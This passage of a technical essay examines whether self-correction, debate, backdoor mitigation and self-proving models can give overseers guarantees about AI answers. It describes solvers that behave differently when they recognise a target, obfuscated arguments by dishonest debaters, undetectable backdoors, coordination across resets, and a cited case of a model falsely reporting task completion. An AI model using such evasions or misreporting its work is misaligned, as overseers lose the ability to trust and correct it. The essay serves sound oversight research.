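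The reductions remain valid, because each one shows that a fast solver for random inputs would give a fast solver for every input. But the lower bound they transfer to random inputs is now weaker or has less evidence behind it. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that 3SUM needs about n¹·⁵ steps. If that conjecture is true, the function that Ball and colleagues derived from 3SUM needs about that many steps on random inputs.

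The orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open, but the strong hypothesis no longer supports it. That support came from splitting a formula's variables into two halves and making one string for each assignment to a half. Each position in the string stands for a clause and contains a 0 if the assignment satisfies it. An orthogonal pair then gives a satisfying assignment for the whole formula, so a fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for satisfiability. The converse does not follow, and Chukhin notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) that nobody has used the new algorithms to solve orthogonal vectors faster. Chukhin also proves the conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of layers when the strings are long enough. This is weak evidence about ordinary programs, since such circuits need exponentially many gates just to tell whether a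 string has an odd number of 1s.

The November 2026 paper on arithmetized orthogonal vectors assumes a quantum version of the strong hypothesis. The new algorithms contradict that version too, because a quantum computer can run them. The paper's reductions still work if we assume directly that orthogonal vectors is hard for quantum computers.

Hardness is therefore a poor guide to whether a problem has a corrector. Multiplication by a constant is easy and the permanent appears to be hard, yet both have one, while a table of unrelated answers can be arbitrarily hard and has none. Usefulness is also a poor guide. For example, deciding whether some short input activates a back door in a given program is NP-complete in general, so the problem has no non-adaptive self-corrector unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A solver can prove that such an input exists by producing it, but an overseer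 told that none exists has no comparable way to check.

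## What an AI's question space would have to supply

The correctors for arithmetic, polynomials and the permanent all rely on the same few facts about their questions. An overseer who wants the same guarantee for an AI model's answers needs six things:

1. Every question has a settled true answer, which a definition or a measurement can provide. If informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, there may be no fixed f for the corrector to recover.
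2. The overseer has measured the solver's error rate on a distribution of questions that it can describe and sample again. If someone else follows the same description and gets a clearly different error rate, the description is too vague.
3. A map turns the chosen question into random ones that look like ordinary draws from that distribution. The overseer can test the map by training a classifier to guess which of two questions a query came from. A classifier that beats chance shows that the map leaks. One that doesn't proves little, since the solver may be better at guessing.
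4. A recovery rule gives the right answer whenever the answers to the queries are right. The overseer must be able to carry it out, and must have a reason to trust it that doesn't come from the solver. A bad rule shows up on questions whose answers the overseer already knows, because it gets a wrong result from right answers.
5. The error rate is below the corrector's threshold, which is 1/4 for the two-query linear corrector. If the rate is too high, the votes usually disagree. But they can also agree on a wrong answer, if the solver's mistakes all fit one false account.
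6. The answer to each query does not depend on the other queries. The overseer can repeat a question after different conversations to see whether the answer changes, but a solver that adapts only when it recognizes its target will pass most such tests.

An overseer who controls the machine can meet the sixth condition for any kind of question by rewinding the model. Whether there is a settled answer, a map and a recovery rule depends on the questions themselves, so better training cannot supply them.

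### When the queries are only roughly random

A map can be useful even if its queries don't exactly follow the measured distribution. Suppose each query is at most C times as likely to be any given question as a draw from that distribution is. If the solver gets a question drawn from the measured distribution wrong with probability at most ε, then it gets each query wrong with probability at most Cε. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k queries gets a wrong answer is at most kCε.

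A perfect map has C = 1. Suppose the overseer works modulo 11 and gets its random number by reducing a random byte modulo 11. The remainders 0, 1 and 2 each come from 24 of the 256 byte values, and the others each come from 23, so C is about 1.03. With two queries and an error rate of 1%, the bound rises only from 2% to about 2.06%.

If C is 100, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. If the map draws its queries evenly from a slice that makes up 1% of the distribution, a solver that is wrong on exactly that slice has an error rate of only 1% over the whole distribution but answers every query incorrectly.

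A majority vote needs each vote to be right more than half the time. With two queries and an error rate of 1%, C must be below 25 to guarantee this, so each query must range over more than 4% of the measured distribution. Extra votes do not relax this requirement, because they all use the same map.

Rewording a question falls far short of a random self-reduction. Suppose the overseer measured the solver's error rate on a million equally likely questions, 50 of which are wordings of the same question. Picking one of those 50 at random makes each 20,000 times as likely as before. If each vote uses one query, the guarantee for majority voting then requires a measured error rate below 0.0025%, or fewer than 25 mistakes in the million. That guarantee is trivial, because a solver with so few mistakes can't be wrong on half of the 50 wordings.

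Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to human judgments by rewording questions as well as asking several people. Rewording helps with errors that depend on the wording, but not with errors about the subject.

The overseer could reduce C by measuring the error rate on a narrower distribution. If questions about back doors make up 0.1% of the original distribution, any map that produces only back-door questions has a C of at least 1,000. Measuring the error rate on back-door questions alone removes that factor of 1,000, but it requires trusted answers about back doors, which the overseer may not have.

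### Arithmetic, code and ordinary language

Three kinds of question show how quickly the conditions stop holding:

| Condition | Arithmetic modulo a prime | The output of a piece of code | A strategic question in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled answer | Yes | Yes, if the code always gives the same output for the same input | Often not |
| Measured distribution | All numbers equally likely | Random inputs | At best, a log of past questions |
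| Map to random questions | Add a random number | Only for some functions | None known |
| Recovery rule | Subtract | Only if the code obeys the rule on every input | Someone's judgment |
| Error rate below the threshold | Testable | Testable by running the code | Hard to test without trusted answers |
| Separate answers | Rewind | Rewind | Rewind |

For arithmetic, the overseer just has to use the same sentence for every query and change only the number.

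Code meets the conditions if the function it computes has a suitable identity. For example, suppose a program adds up the bytes of a file modulo 256. The overseer can use the linear corrector by adding a random byte to each byte of the file, asking the AI for the program's output on the resulting file and on the random bytes alone, and subtracting the second answer from the first.

Many relations between inputs and outputs are reliable but don't hide the question. Shuffling a list does not change the result of sorting it, so an overseer might ask the AI to sort several shuffled copies. If the AI is wrong whenever a list contains the number 7, its error rate on random lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 999 is only 2%. But if the chosen list contains a 7, so does every shuffled copy, and every vote can be wrong. For a list of 20 different numbers, C is about 4 × 10⁴¹.

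Correction can also hide the fault the overseer is looking for. Suppose the program that adds up bytes has a back door and returns 0 for one secret file. An AI that reads the code correctly will report 0 for that file. The corrector asks the AI only about random files, on which the program behaves normally, so the corrector returns the ordinary sum. The corrected answer is wrong even though every answer from the AI was right, because the recovery rule describes what the program was meant to compute. The overseer should also ask about the file directly, and investigate if the direct and corrected answers differ.

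Factual questions in ordinary language often have settled answers but few useful relations to each other. For example, a person's year of birth is their year of death minus their age at death, give or take a year. The queries for year of death and age at death concern the same person, so an AI with false information about that person can get both wrong. If each query is one of a million equally likely questions, C is a million. Most facts are less closely related than these, and independent answers can't be corrected.

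A strategic question, such as whether a company should delay a product by three months, fails nearly every condition. The overseer could split it into questions about costs, competitors and risks, but these are all about the same decision, and combining their answers takes judgment. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use "fuzzy" for tasks without clear evaluation criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because people can't supply reliable answers to test against.

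Error rates can also be high on simple questions if the circumstances are difficult. Bowkis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and falsely reported completing them in 29% of samples. Whether the model finished a task is a question with a definite answer, but the 29% rate exceeds the threshold for the two-query linear corrector.

### Accepting some wrong answers

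The questions that matter for safety meet few of these conditions, so one approach is to accept some errors and limit the harm they can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might argue for this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch is a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company and is somewhat better at it than people are. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center.

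The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it during deployment to hold its error rate at or below ε. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The developers have to show that the agent is very unlikely to take Z or more bad actions in one run.

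For example, suppose each run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 50. The agent then takes at most ten bad actions per run on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of 50 bad actions in one run is below 10⁻¹⁸. But an agent that behaves perfectly in four runs and takes 50 bad actions in the fifth has the same average. The resets are meant to prevent coordination between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that resets might not be enough, because copies of the same model could coordinate without communicating, by each working out what the others would do.

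In the plan's final check, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps if each debate has a separate chance of exposing a flaw. If judges reliably miss a certain kind of flaw, more debates won't expose it, just as rewording a question won't expose an answer that is wrong under every wording.

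The case for this approach is good in the right setting. It needs no map or recovery rule, and early research agents could do important safety work under restrictions like these. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about more severe errors. If so, the errors that get through would be mild.

However, the plan needs evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also expect the most dangerous systems to be used in settings that don't tolerate errors. If one false answer about a back door is enough to cause a disaster, Z is 1, and an error rate of 0.1% is far too high for a run of 10,000 actions.

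### Debates in which no one can find the flaw

Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts such that neither side can find the false part. For example, suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. The debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 100 claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number.

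In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

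If only one of the 100 ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover then gets very little reward, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw either.

An honest prover needs a stable argument, one that does not depend too closely on the exact probabilities of its parts. In the main theorem, if every estimate is off by less than η, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than η/2. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is not stable. If each step's probability drops from 100% to 99%, the probability that they are all right drops to 37%. A majority vote of 11 parts is much more stable. If all 11 are true and each estimate drops from 100% to 90%, the probability of a true majority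 is still above 99.9%.

If the prover can answer every part and the arguments are stable on nearly all questions, then successful training produces a prover that answers more than a fraction 1 - 4η of questions correctly. Training counts as successful when the prover does nearly as well as it can against an estimator that responds well to it. The guarantee is only an average over questions, so if η is 1%, the prover could answer up to 4% of questions wrongly, including the serious ones.

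The protocol discourages dishonesty even when arguments are unstable. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with only moderately more computation than the prover uses, so instability mainly deprives the overseer of useful answers. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on the paper, Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, points out that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

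Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable if enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment in it. The prover replaces each judgment with a majority vote over its evidence. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check.

Irving notes in the same discussion that extending a problem to polynomials over a finite field would always provide plenty of independent evidence. Lipton's corrector uses this redundancy. But the prover must also know the answers to the new questions, and a model that can judge a contract has no particular ability to evaluate a polynomial built from millions of such judgments.

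### A guarantee for each question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed their guarantee had to be an average over questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable problems. In its protocol, Alice splits a claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. If Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

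For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick from the 66 finds an error more than a quarter of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, so Bob can object.

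If each level of a three-level debate gives Bob at least a one in four chance, he catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. After 293 debates, the chance that he has missed it every time is below 1%. Checking every part at every level would take 970,299 human judgments. If an argument has 99 parts that must all be true, Bob's chance is 1 in 99 per level, and debate no longer reduces the number of judgments needed.

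This guarantee holds for every question, like a self-corrector's, and it doesn't require a measured error rate for the AI. A self-corrector uses randomness to disguise the question so that the solver can't tell which answers matter. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice knows the question, but Bob chooses at random which answer to check, and she has to commit to her answers before she learns his choice.

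A true claim can't win under these rules if all the arguments for it are sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given argument, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can work with substantially fewer judgments than theirs. The single-prover proofs with rewinding depend on a similar robustness, and Guan and colleagues say their experiments don't establish it for more complex tasks.

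### When the people make the mistakes

Li and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the person at the end of the debate judges correctly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers what happens if people are wrong on a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. With debaters of unlimited ability, a claim then wins only if some argument for it survives every such set.

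The problem of C returns here. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters lead them to. Debaters could steer toward strange questions that people rarely encounter and usually get wrong. If these make up 1% of normal questions, C is 100, and people could get all of them wrong while still answering 99% of normal questions correctly.

A commenter on Irving's proposal asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. The commenter also pointed out that an attacker could overrule every answer relevant to one claim, since the questions involved are a tiny fraction of all questions. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of the answers. Failing that, he suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. That would show how much error the protocol can tolerate,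 but not how often people are wrong.

### Making unreliable arguments reliable

In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed how to build reliable computing systems from unreliable components by using many copies and majority votes. Results of this kind are called threshold theorems because they hold when each component's error rate is below some limit. UK AISI has asked researchers to develop similar theorems for arguments in natural language.

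Suppose each piece of evidence has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. The majority of three pieces is wrong 2.8% of the time. Taking the majority of three such results reduces the error to 0.23%, and another level reduces it to about 0.002%. A theorem that established this kind of error reduction for ordinary arguments would let an overseer get a reliable conclusion from many unreliable judgments without an algebraic identity.

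These figures assume that the votes' errors are independent. If all the evidence shares a source that is misleading 5% of the time, no number of votes can bring the error below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI models' outputs may be more closely correlated than people's, because the models share weights, training data and training methods. They doubt that existing oversight methods, including debate, have a good way to combine correlated evidence. UK AISI similarly says that human judges' biases are highly correlated across people and over time.

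Most real arguments also have at least one step that a vote can't protect. UK AISI gives the example of a debater who explains what a question means and then presents evidence. If the explanation is wrong, all the evidence may support the answer to a different question. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows where these steps are, an assumption UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in natural language. UK AISI hopes to show that arguments need less stability if the aim is only to prevent deliberate mistakes, since it expects accidental ones to do less damage.

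UK AISI's suggestion of averaging over many outputs also depends on independent errors, so it can't correct an answer that is reliably wrong. It does protect against occasional lapses, including dishonest ones. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error each time it answers, the majority of 11 answers is wrong less than once in a billion times. Buhl and colleagues hope to do something similar with actions, by having the agent generate many candidates before it takes any.

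## Attempts to apply self-correction to trained models

Anyone who controls a model's training can give it a back door that makes it reliably wrong on inputs they choose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, cite a 2022 proof that some back doors cannot be detected without breaking standard cryptography. They show that an overseer can sometimes use the methods of self-correction to remove a back door without finding it.

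In one example, a tax office buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is right about 90% of returns, but the seller has secretly made it approve every return from a list of favored people. The office can measure the model's accuracy but cannot find the list.

### Removing a back door without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues call a procedure of this kind a mitigator. They define its security by comparison with a clean model, which the overseer specifies independently of the seller's model. A mitigator is secure if its answers are practically the same as the clean model's whenever the seller's model has a low enough error rate, whether or not the seller planted a back door.

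A global mitigator produces a complete replacement model. A local mitigator takes one question and returns one answer, as a self-corrector does. Both must take less work than training a new model, because an overseer with enough trusted examples could always do that instead.

Both kinds need the seller's model to have a low error rate, which the overseer can measure on a random sample of questions with trusted answers. They also need the true answers to follow a known kind of pattern, which is the only security assumption and doesn't depend on the seller.

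*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple way for the overseer to leave most of the work of measuring a model's accuracy to the seller. The overseer picks many random questions, the seller reports which ones the model gets right, and the overseer checks a few of these reports at random. For a margin of one percentage point, the overseer evaluates on the order of 100 answers instead of 10,000. If the seller's and overseer's judges may disagree about 3% of questions, no such method can work with a margin below six points. The method measures only average accuracy, so a model with a back door can pass.

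**Linear functions.** Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n real numbers, plus a constant, and questions are drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region. The usual corrector can fail because x + r may fall outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues draw two points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed over the region. A linear fit to the model's answers at these points gives an estimate at x. The overseer repeats this and takes the median estimate.

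The method requires precise answers when n is large. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and x is its center. Fewer than three in 100,000 random points lie within 90% of the radius, so both queries will almost always be near the surface. If they are at 98% and 99% of the radius, the estimate is 99 times the first answer minus 98 times the second. An error of 0.001 in each answer could change the estimate by almost 0.2.

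In general, to get within δ of the right answer at every x, the overseer needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most questions. The number of queries does not depend on n. The correction itself uses no trusted answers, whereas fitting a new linear model would take at least on the order of n.

A seller can still choose where within the margin δ each answer falls. Goldwasser and colleagues' second version prevents a systematic bias if the noise in the true answers is harmless. It compares the model with some trusted answers, estimates the bias, and subtracts it. It also amplifies errors less, by a factor of about n⁰·⁹ instead of n. For a function of 1,000 variables, that is roughly 500 instead of 1,000.

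For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the overseer uses d + 1 points on a line through x, and the model may be badly wrong on up to 1/(20d) of questions. Smaller errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 730 million for n = 100 and d = 3, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

**Fourier-structured functions.** The global mitigator is for functions of n yes-or-no features, each written as 1 or -1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the features. For example, the majority of three features is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ - x₁x₂x₃)/2. The weights in these sums are the same ones that linear functions get in Raskhodnikova's proof.

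Suppose the true answer is the majority of three features out of 1,000, and the model is wrong on 5% of inputs. Wherever the errors are, they can change each parity's weight by at most 0.1. The four parities that make up the majority function therefore still have weights of at least 0.4 in absolute value, and all the others have at most 0.1. Goldreich and Levin's method finds these four by querying the model. The overseer then estimates their weights from trusted answers and builds a new model from them, so the seller's errors don't affect the result.

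The method works if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size and the model's average squared error is at most a small multiple of τ². Decision trees of depth at most ten over 1,024 features meet the first condition with τ = 1/512. For these trees, the seller's model must have an error rate on the order of one in a million. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, and the overseer avoids having to learn the function from random examples, which takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps with the standard algorithm.

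### Why this does not cover every classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no secure mitigator can work for every distribution, because answers can't be corrected when they are unrelated to one another. Nobody has shown that tax fraud follows a low-degree polynomial, and real tax returns are not spread evenly over a convex region. Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

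Even when the conditions hold, the mitigator returns the clean model's answer, which may be wrong. If fraud were a linear function of a return's entries for all but a few returns, the mitigator would wrongly give the linear answer for those few too. The seller would have no control over these errors.

A more common defense, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many inputs close to x and combines the answers. It needs no algebraic identity and protects well against small changes to the input. But a seller can make the model wrong on all the inputs near x with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

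Some tasks that researchers use to study neural networks have exact reductions. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses one to prove a result about what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do without writing out their reasoning. The task is to combine a long sequence of operations, such as shuffles of the same cards, into one. The reduction inserts a random operation between each pair of neighboring operations and cancels it in the next step.

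For instance, the sequence 3, 5, 4 has total 2 under addition modulo 10. The overseer draws four random numbers, say 7, 2, 9 and 1. It subtracts one random number from each entry and adds the next, which gives 8, 2, 6. The new sequence is uniformly random, whatever the original was. Its total is 6. The overseer then adds the first random number, 7, and subtracts the last, 1, to get 12, or 2 modulo 10. Each vote takes one query, so it is wrong only as often as the model is on random sequences, and a majority vote can correct any fixed model with an error rate below one half.

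### Searching for reductions automatically

For decades, experts have had to work out every reduction by hand. Erata and colleagues built a program called Bitween that searches for them. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Draw random values of x and r, and run a program for the function f on x, r, x + r, x - r and x × r.
2. Multiply the results together in every combination up to a chosen degree, usually 2 or 3.
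3. Use linear regression to find weights that make a sum of these products equal to one of the values, dropping terms with tiny weights and fitting again.
4. Round the weights to simple fractions, and use the computer algebra program SymPy to check that the two sides are always equal.

For f(x) = x², one such identity is f(x) = ½f(x + r) + ½f(x - r) - f(r). With x = 3 and r = 2, the right-hand side is 12.5 + 0.5 - 4 = 9.

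Bitween's best-known result concerns the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. From 15 random pairs of x and r, it found

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) - 1) ÷ (2σ(x + r)σ(r) - σ(x + r) - σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known reduction for the sigmoid. To check it at one point, let x = ln 2 and r = ln 3. Then σ(x) = 2/3, σ(r) = 3/4 and σ(x + r) = 6/7. The numerator is 6/7 × (-1/4) = -6/28, and the denominator is 36/28 - 24/28 - 21/28 = -9/28. Their ratio is 2/3, which equals σ(x).

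The identity holds in general because a probability of σ(x) corresponds to odds of eˣ, which equal eˣ⁺ʳ divided by eʳ. Converting those odds back into a probability gives the formula.

Erata and colleagues tested Bitween on 80 functions, including trigonometric functions, logarithms and functions used in machine learning. Using linear regression, Bitween found reductions for 43 of them (54%), taking five seconds on average. Three other search methods found reductions for 32% to 51% of the functions.

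The basic version can only use its fixed list of queries. It finds nothing for f(x) = e^(x²), for example, because the list lacks the useful query √(x² + r²), which gives f(x) = f(√(x² + r²)) ÷ f(r). In a second version, a language-model agent proposes new queries and tests them with Bitween's regression and verification tools. When an identity fails the check, the tool returns the remainder after simplification, and the agent can often repair the identity by subtracting it.

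With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent found reductions for 64 of the 80 functions. The same model without the tools found them for 51, and 172 of its proposed identities failed verification, compared with 26 for the agent. The tools did not help GPT-OSS-120B, which used them less and covered 59% of the functions with them and 62% without. Today's models are much stronger than either, so they could probably find reductions for more than 64.

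### From an identity to a corrector

A corrector needs an identity whose queries hide x, and some of Bitween's identities hide very little. For example, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the overseer adds r to both of two scores, but this leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. A solver that is wrong whenever the scores differ by exactly 2 will therefore be wrong on every query made from such a pair.

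Rounding can also make an exact identity useless. If x is 0 and r is 10, σ(x + r) and σ(r) are both about 0.99995. A solver that rounds to three decimal places returns 1 both times, and the sigmoid formula becomes zero divided by zero.

A regression can also fit an identity that holds only approximately or only on the sampled points, so each discovery still needs a proof. Linear regression produced 87 identities that passed SymPy's check and 46 that failed. The proof requires a formula for the function. If an overseer ran Bitween on a model's answers to questions with no formula, Bitween might find a pattern in the model's mistakes, and the overseer would have no independent way to notice. Failing to find a reduction is weak evidence that none exists, since Bitween searches only a limited set of queries and low-degree formulas.

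### Training a model to prove each answer

An overseer can get a guarantee for a single answer without any reduction if the model supplies a proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains such models, which it calls self-proving. A later version is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

The model gives an answer, then takes part in an interactive proof with a verifier, an ordinary program that people have written and analyzed. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question and however powerful the model. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer on at least a fraction β of random questions. Such a model is therefore right on at least a fraction β - s of them.

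Only β depends on training. The bound s is a property of the verifier and holds for every question, even one chosen by an adversary. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know the model's error rate or hide the question, nor rewind the model, because the proof allows for a prover that remembers everything. This setup resembles a program checker, but a checker can only query the solver for more values of f, while a self-proving model can learn to send any kind of proof.

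Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the model can prove it by supplying the multipliers 1 and -1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 - 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any sum of multiples of two numbers is a multiple of their greatest common divisor, and no number that divides both can be larger than that divisor. An answer that passes both checks must therefore be the greatest common divisor, so s is zero.

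"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate successful proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model can already produce some proofs that the verifier accepts.

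The experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The results on 1,000 new pairs were:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

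The model learned to give the right answer much more easily than to prove it. Reinforcement learning improved a model that could at first prove fewer than half of its answers, but it took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps worked better and took just over an hour. These steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the multipliers by repeated division, and the verifier receives the proof without them. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

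For the best model, about 960 answers in 1,000 came with a valid proof, which guaranteed that they were right. Of the remaining 40, about 26 were right but unproved and 14 were wrong. The overseer can't tell these two groups apart, but it knows not to rely on either. A dishonest model could still choose which answers to leave unproved, as a solver can with a relaxed decoder.

Transcript learning needs a supply of valid proofs, which may be hard to find for harder tasks. Sometimes it is easier to create a question and its proof together. For example, finding the prime factors of p - 1 for a given large prime p can be very hard, but one can multiply some primes together, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. A model trained on questions made this way may learn their quirks and do worse on others. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds with enough examples, but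 they assume a concave training objective, which deep networks don't generally have.

This reinforcement learning method is closely related to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a widespread way to train language models. Training with a verifier does not itself provide the guarantee, so the overseer still has to run a sound verifier on each answer it wants to use.

### What each approach assumes

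| | Back-door removal | Bitween | Self-proving models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | True answers follow a known kind of pattern over a known distribution | A mathematical function with a formula | Right answers have proofs that are quick to check |
| Model | Low error rate, but possibly malicious | A program accurate enough to reveal an identity | Able to learn to write proofs, but possibly malicious |
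| What the overseer must trust | The assumed pattern, and sometimes a sample of true answers | The algebraic proof of the identity | The verifier |
| If the model is wrong about the chosen question | The overseer gets the clean model's answer, within a margin | A corrector can use the identity, if its queries are random enough | The verifier almost certainly rejects the answer |

All three approaches need a precise description of the task. Self-proving models need the least structure, because a proof can exist even when the answer has no useful relation to the answers at random points. But each task needs its own verifier, and Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task.

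Nobody can write such a verifier to check, for example, whether a program does what its users asked for in ordinary language. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) propose training the verifier as well. A weaker but trusted network learns to question a stronger one and decide whether to believe it. They test this on a small graph problem and on judging code. A trained verifier can handle tasks that nobody has formalized, but it has no proof that it rejects false claims. They also show that in an earlier version of this training game, by Anil and colleagues, even a verifier at the game's equilibrium may not give a valid proof system. An overseer can train for a low chance of error on every question, but can measure the result only on the available examples.
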